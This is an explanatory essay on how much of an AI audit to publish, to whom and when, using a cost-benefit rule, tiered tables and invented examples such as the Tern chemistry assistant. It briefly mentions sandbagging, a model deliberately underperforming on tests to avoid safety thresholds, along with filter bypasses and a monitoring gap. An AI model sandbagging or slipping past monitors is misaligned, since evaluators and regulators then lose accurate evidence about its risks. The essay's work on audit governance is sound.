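Two years after that proposal, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a study of the tools AI auditors use, found no registries of audit reports. California has since passed a law requiring AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, but registration alone won't make their audit results public.

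Brundage and colleagues would also give the public a summary in a standard format and a tracker of each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Charnock and colleagues go much further, calling for a detailed report with evidence at least every quarter, followed by a public response from the company. The company would say which recommendations it will adopt and by when, and explain why it rejects the others.

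*Key Institutional Considerations*, a paper on licensed bodies that would check AI systems, proposes a short public statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. But it divides the rest of the findings among more kinds of readers. If Pellwick, the invented retailer, used a hiring tool built on another company's model, Pellwick would learn how the tool treats its applicants and the other company would learn about faults in its model, but neither would see the other's secrets. Organisations that write standards would get anonymised patterns from many evaluations.

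Some of these differences arise because the subjects differ. Charnock and colleagues write about a few companies whose internal systems outsiders can't otherwise test, and a detailed quarterly report would be excessive for a shop's hiring tool. But there is also a real disagreement about whether the public should accept an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), instead advises evaluators to publish by default and justify what they leave out. It lists three things to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, testing insights that would help attackers, and test questions that developers might later use to train their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* also favours publication. It warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments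 increasingly rely on private disclosure, which can't build public trust by itself.

The sharpest dispute is over who controls the text of an evaluator's report. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared for their trade secrets.

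Charnock and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company could redact only a narrow range of sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. They also consider an "exit clause", under which a company could block the findings but would still have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade more companies to take part, but Charnock and colleagues recommend a guarantee that companies can't block findings. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes about redaction to arbitration, so neither the company nor the evaluator would make the final decision.

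ISED says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. An auditor can't tell from this whether a more dangerous system calls for more publication or less, but a simple calculation can help.

### A rule for one layer at a time

The following rule is an illustration, and no regulator uses it. It applies to one report layer at a time and needs four numbers:

- H is the harm the system could cause, in dollars.
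- q is how much the release would lower the probability of that harm, for example because outsiders notice a mistake or customers demand a repair.
- p is how much the release would raise that probability by helping attackers.
- C is the commercial cost of the release.

The auditor should release the layer when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

qH > pH + C

Dividing both sides by H gives:

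q > p + C/H

As the possible harm grows, the value of outside scrutiny and the damage from helping attackers increase in the same proportion. Severity alone therefore doesn't justify secrecy. A company that considers its model too dangerous to discuss still has to show that releasing a given layer of the audit results would help attackers more than everyone else. Commercial objections weaken as the possible harm grows, because the commercial cost of disclosure becomes smaller relative to that harm (C/H shrinks).

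Suppose C is $1 million and q is 0.001, so a release lowers the chance of harm by one in a thousand. One system could cause $10 million of harm, for example a hiring tool that unfairly costs 100,000 applicants an average of $100 each. Another could cause $10 billion of harm by helping someone carry out a major cyberattack. The table shows the net benefit of releasing three different things about each system.

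| What the auditor releases | p | Net benefit if H is $10 million | Net benefit if H is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | 0 | −$990,000 | +$9 million |
| Details of an unfixed flaw that attackers could exploit | 0.01 | −$1.09 million | −$91 million |
| The same details after the fix | 0.0001 | −$991,000 | +$8 million |

For the more dangerous system, publishing the summary prevents an expected $10 million of harm and costs $1 million. Publishing the unfixed flaw also prevents $10 million of harm, but it adds $100 million of harm by helping attackers. That release is not worthwhile at any value of H, because p is larger than q. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, p falls below q, and publishing the details is worthwhile if H is above about $1.1 billion.

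If the hiring tool's owner could prepare a summary of selection rates for $5,000, the expected benefit of $10,000 would justify publishing it. The middle column seems to favor publishing nothing only because the assumed cost there is $1 million, which is far too high for posting a table.

What counts as a commercial cost also matters. Suppose that Brackwater, the invented company behind the chemistry assistant Tern, expects to lose $1 million if it publishes the audit of its filter. Of that, $900,000 is profit from customers who would switch to a competitor's safer product. Those customers would be better off and the competitor would gain the business, so only the other $100,000 clearly belongs in C. That amount covers preparing the report and the value of methods that competitors could copy.

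The other three quantities in the rule, q, p and C, also depend on who reads the layer. Suppose the auditor gives details of the unfixed flaw only to a regulator, who can insist on a repair. Then q might be 0.0005, p might be 0.00001 because the file could leak, and C might be $100,000. If H is $10 billion, the regulator's access prevents an expected $5 million of harm, at a total cost of $200,000. The regulator should therefore see these details, even though they should be withheld from the public.

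*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit regimes and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where outsiders could suffer more harm and the information was more sensitive. In aircraft certification, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. The study didn't measure how well any of these regimes worked, so it isn't evidence of what governments should choose.

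### What the rule leaves out

Regulators can only make rough estimates of q and p. When the US government had to decide whether to put chemical accident estimates online, its agencies could not say how many deaths either choice would prevent or cause. But some decisions stay the same even when the estimates are far off. In the example with $10 billion of possible harm, disclosing the fixed flaw is worthwhile as long as q is above 0.0002, a fifth of the assumed value. Disclosing the unfixed flaw would be worthwhile only if the estimate of p were more than 11 times too high. A regulator can therefore work with rough estimates if it checks whether a plausible error would reverse the decision.

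Under the rule, cutting the probability of a $10 billion loss by one in a thousand is also worth exactly $10 million. Most people would pay more than that to avoid a catastrophe from which a country might not recover, and there is no agreed price for thousands of deaths. Giving extreme losses more weight increases both the value of scrutiny and the expected harm from helping attackers, so it doesn't by itself favour secrecy. It does make irreversible mistakes worse, and publication is hard to reverse, but the catastrophe could also happen while the information is still secret.

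Publication can also affect the next audit. An engineer who sees a colleague's frank remark in a public report may say less when the auditors return, and the auditors may then miss a fault. The rule includes only the effects of the current release, so following it will tend to mean publishing too much from interviews. Publishing test results carries less of this risk, because a filter performs the same whether or not its results will be published.

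Finally, the company bears most of the cost of publishing (C), while strangers may bear most of the harm (H). Suppose the company would pay only 1% of a $10 billion disaster, or $100 million, in damages and lost business. Publishing a summary that lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.001 would save the company an expected $100,000 but cost it $1 million. The company would rationally keep the summary private, although publishing it would leave society an expected $9 million better off. Someone other than the company should therefore apply the rule.

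A single total for the harm also doesn't show who suffers it. The hiring tool's $10 million in harm might fall almost entirely on older women. Each of them has an interest in knowing whether the tool treats her fairly, even if her knowing doesn't change the tool. The rule doesn't count that interest, which is another reason to publish hiring audits when the calculation is close.

### Tiers for three kinds of system

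The table applies the rule to three systems. The time limits are illustrative and run from the end of the audit unless the table gives another starting point.

| Report layer | Hiring tool | Medical triage system | Model with dangerous cyber or biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and scope | Public: at once | Public: at once | Public: when the audit begins |
| Conclusion | Public: within 30 days | Hospitals and regulator: same day. Public: within 7 days | Developer's board and regulator: same day. Public: within 30 days, even if a flaw is still open |
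| Evidence | Public: within 30 days, as totals that identify no applicant | Hospitals and regulator: same day. Public: within 30 days, without patient records | Regulator: same day. Vetted readers: within 90 days. Public: after a retest confirms the fix, with redactions |
| Harmful detail | Regulator and vetted researchers: on request, for details that would help applicants cheat | Developer and regulator: same day, for security holes. Public: after the fix | Regulator and people who repair or retest the safeguards: same day. Public: no automatic release |

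An audit of a hiring tool contains little that would help anyone cause serious harm, so p is close to zero for nearly every layer. The 30-day delay gives the employer time to check the figures. With a longer delay, more people would apply for jobs without knowing the result.

Suppose an audit finds that a medical triage system, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, gives women with heart attacks too low a priority. The possible harm is severe, but an attacker gains almost nothing from the finding, and doctors who know about it can check those patients themselves. Keeping the finding private while the developer fixes the system would therefore protect nobody.

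American practice for new medical devices is more cautious about disclosure. According to Raji and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration releases no information about devices in its premarket approval process until it has made a decision. It then publishes only a summary of safety and effectiveness, along with limited data. Waiting makes some sense before a device is on sale, because few patients depend on it yet, but it would make much less sense for a fault in a system that hospitals already use.

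The third column requires the most secrecy about details, but the public still gets the conclusion. For example, the developer might have to announce that its safeguards against biological misuse fall short of its own standard. This would help attackers a little by telling them which model to try. The 30 days give the developer a chance to first repair the safeguard or restrict access to the model.

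Vetted readers see the evidence before the public does, so it matters how they are chosen. Requiring university employment would exclude the journalists and civil society groups that Hartmann and colleagues want to include, but some of them would qualify if readers were instead judged on their security precautions and conflicts of interest.

Repairing a safeguard makes some harmful details safe to publish but not others. In the Tern audit, the wording of a request that got past the filter becomes less useful once the filter blocks it. But if Tern answered that request with working instructions for making a poison, the instructions remain dangerous because a reader could follow them without using Tern, so they should stay unpublished even after a disclosure deadline passes. The ISED guide suggests that evaluators instead describe how they created and checked a dataset containing such material,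 and perhaps add artificial examples, so that readers can still judge the test.

### Delay in software security

The best-known precedent for delaying publication is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program tells its developer privately, and the details come out after the developer has fixed it. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the developer released a fix in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users could install the fix. If the developer missed the deadline, the team could publish anyway.

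That year Project Zero also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product it was in and when the deadline would expire. It thus released one layer of the report, the flaw's existence, months before the details.

Researchers also need protection from the companies they report to. According to Charnock and colleagues, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to make similar promises, provide a channel for reports and not suspend the accounts of people who test their models in good faith.

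The Tern audit could follow the same pattern. Suppose Ostrey, Tern's auditor, tells Brackwater on 1 April that the filter is weaker in Spanish. A week later, Ostrey announces that it has reported a serious flaw in Tern's safeguards, with a deadline of 30 June. If Brackwater retrains the filter and Ostrey confirms on 20 May that the repair worked, the public reads about the Spanish results in June. If Brackwater does nothing, the public learns on 30 June that the flaw has not been fixed.

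An auditor can publish before the ninety-day limit if the flaw is fixed quickly. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents in March 2026, it found a bug that left some agents unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. An auditor has little reason to keep a flaw like that private for the full ninety days, unless the fix is incomplete or the same bug exists elsewhere.

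Users who read about an unfixed flaw in an email program can stop using the program, but people who read that an AI model gives instructions for making a pathogen can't stop a stranger from using the model. So when a developer misses the deadline for fixing a flaw of this kind, the auditor should publish the conclusion but give the details only to a regulator that can restrict the model. Charnock and colleagues also propose taking particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body, although they expect this to be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

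It can also be hard to tell whether a flaw in an AI model is fixed. A retrained filter may block the exact requests Ostrey reported but still allow the same requests in different words. A method that gets past Brackwater's filter might also work on competitors' models, so Ostrey may have to warn several companies and wait for the slowest to fix it. If Brackwater had let people download Tern, old copies would still have the flaw. In each case p stays higher than it would after an ordinary software repair, so some details should stay private for longer.

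### Developers who understate the risk

If dangerous systems face stricter rules, developers have a reason to make their systems look safe. An employer whose program ranks applicants could say that it only organises their files. A developer could test a model with easy questions and report that it knows little about biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues also warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test to stay below a safety threshold.

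A fine may not be enough to deter false claims. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by falsely claiming that its system belongs in a lower tier, and a regulator catches one false claim in ten. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under New York's RAISE Act, would cost the developer only $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the false claim unprofitable, unless the developer also feared for its reputation.

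It would be better if someone other than the developer chose the tier. *Key Institutional Considerations* would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need an independent evaluation, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people the system affects, and whether they can contest its decisions. The same model might need an evaluation when an employer uses it to screen applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. The paper also criticises proposals that focus on catastrophes. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The hiring tool in the earlier example, which costs applicants $10 million in total, would not reach that threshold.

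An auditor could then apply the criteria and keep a system in the higher tier until the developer provides enough evidence to move it down. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. *Key Institutional Considerations* would let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

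Developers might also overstate the risk to hide the details of an embarrassing audit, because the highest tier keeps more evidence from the public. The tiers in the table reduce this temptation, because the public gets the audit's conclusion at every tier and a regulator gets the full report at the highest.

Risk tiers cannot account for a capability that nobody has found. Auditors may miss something a model can do, and users may discover it months later. Placing every uncertain system in the highest tier would reduce this danger, but it would impose heavy costs on many small developers whose products turn out to be harmless.

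### Security as an excuse

Companies and governments can nearly always argue that disclosing a detail might help an attacker. The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, has criticised the White House for keeping its process for testing AI models secret. It accepts that officials should withhold information that could aid a cyberattack, but sees no justification for withholding basic definitions, such as what counts as a "covered model". Secrecy also leaves people wondering whether a company won approval through its political connections.

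Under the rule, a company that wants to redact a passage for security should have to explain how an attacker would use it and why a less detailed version wouldn't be safe. Suppose Brackwater wants to remove the whole section on Spanish requests. It could probably show that the exact wording would help an attacker, but it would struggle to show the same for the statement that Tern's filter blocked 87.5% of the Spanish requests, particularly after the repair. An independent reviewer could then let Brackwater redact the wording but not the figure.

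Each security redaction should also expire after a fixed period, such as a year, unless the company gives a new reason to keep it. By then, the company will have fixed many of the flaws that the redacted details describe.

Readers also need some assurance that the company won't secretly change the hidden passage before releasing it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, suggests noting any cryptographic commitments, such as hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Changing a single letter produces a different code, and with a good method, nobody can practically recover a long, unpredictable text from its code. If Ostrey redacts a page in 2027 but publishes the hash of its full text, anyone can recalculate the hash when the page is released in 2028 and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

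An outsider could guess the contents of a short passage and check the guess by comparing hashes. Ostrey can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the passage before calculating the hash, and releasing the string with the page.

A hash can't show whether the company had a good reason to hide the page. A reviewer still has to judge that, and is likely to approve too many redactions, because reviewers will be blamed if they release a passage that later helps an attacker, but hardly anyone will notice if they keep a harmless one secret. Publishing how many redactions each reviewer approves and rejects would reveal a reviewer who approves them all, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether individual decisions were right.

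### Models that change after the audit

A developer can change a model at any time, so *Evaluation Cards* asks whether the evaluators tested the version that the developer released. *Key Institutional Considerations* would limit each finding to the version and uses that the evaluators examined. Under that rule, a summary of Tern's audit would have to specify that the result applies to version 4 of the filter, in English and Spanish, rather than report only that Tern passed.

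Brundage and colleagues go further and propose a live certificate whose status would drop automatically if a condition behind the audit's conclusion changed. They would review slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would prompt extra reviews, and automated tests would check the model's behaviour continuously.

For Tern, Ostrey could run an automated test of 1,000 prohibited requests in Spanish after every update. If the filter still blocks 99% of such requests, ten will get through on average. Ostrey could mark the audit's conclusion as out of date whenever 20 or more got through. An unchanged filter would trigger that warning by chance in fewer than one in 200 tests. Ostrey would have to keep the requests private, because Brackwater could otherwise train the filter on them and pass the test without making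 Tern safer.

An automated test can detect only the problems its designers thought of. An update might leave the Spanish results unchanged but give Tern access to laboratory equipment, which would matter far more. Ostrey would have to learn about that change from Brackwater, which might not report it or might consider it minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new certificate. If the threshold is too low, a company that updates its model every week will need constant audits. If it is too high, small updates could add up to a model the auditors never examined, while its registry entry stayed the same.
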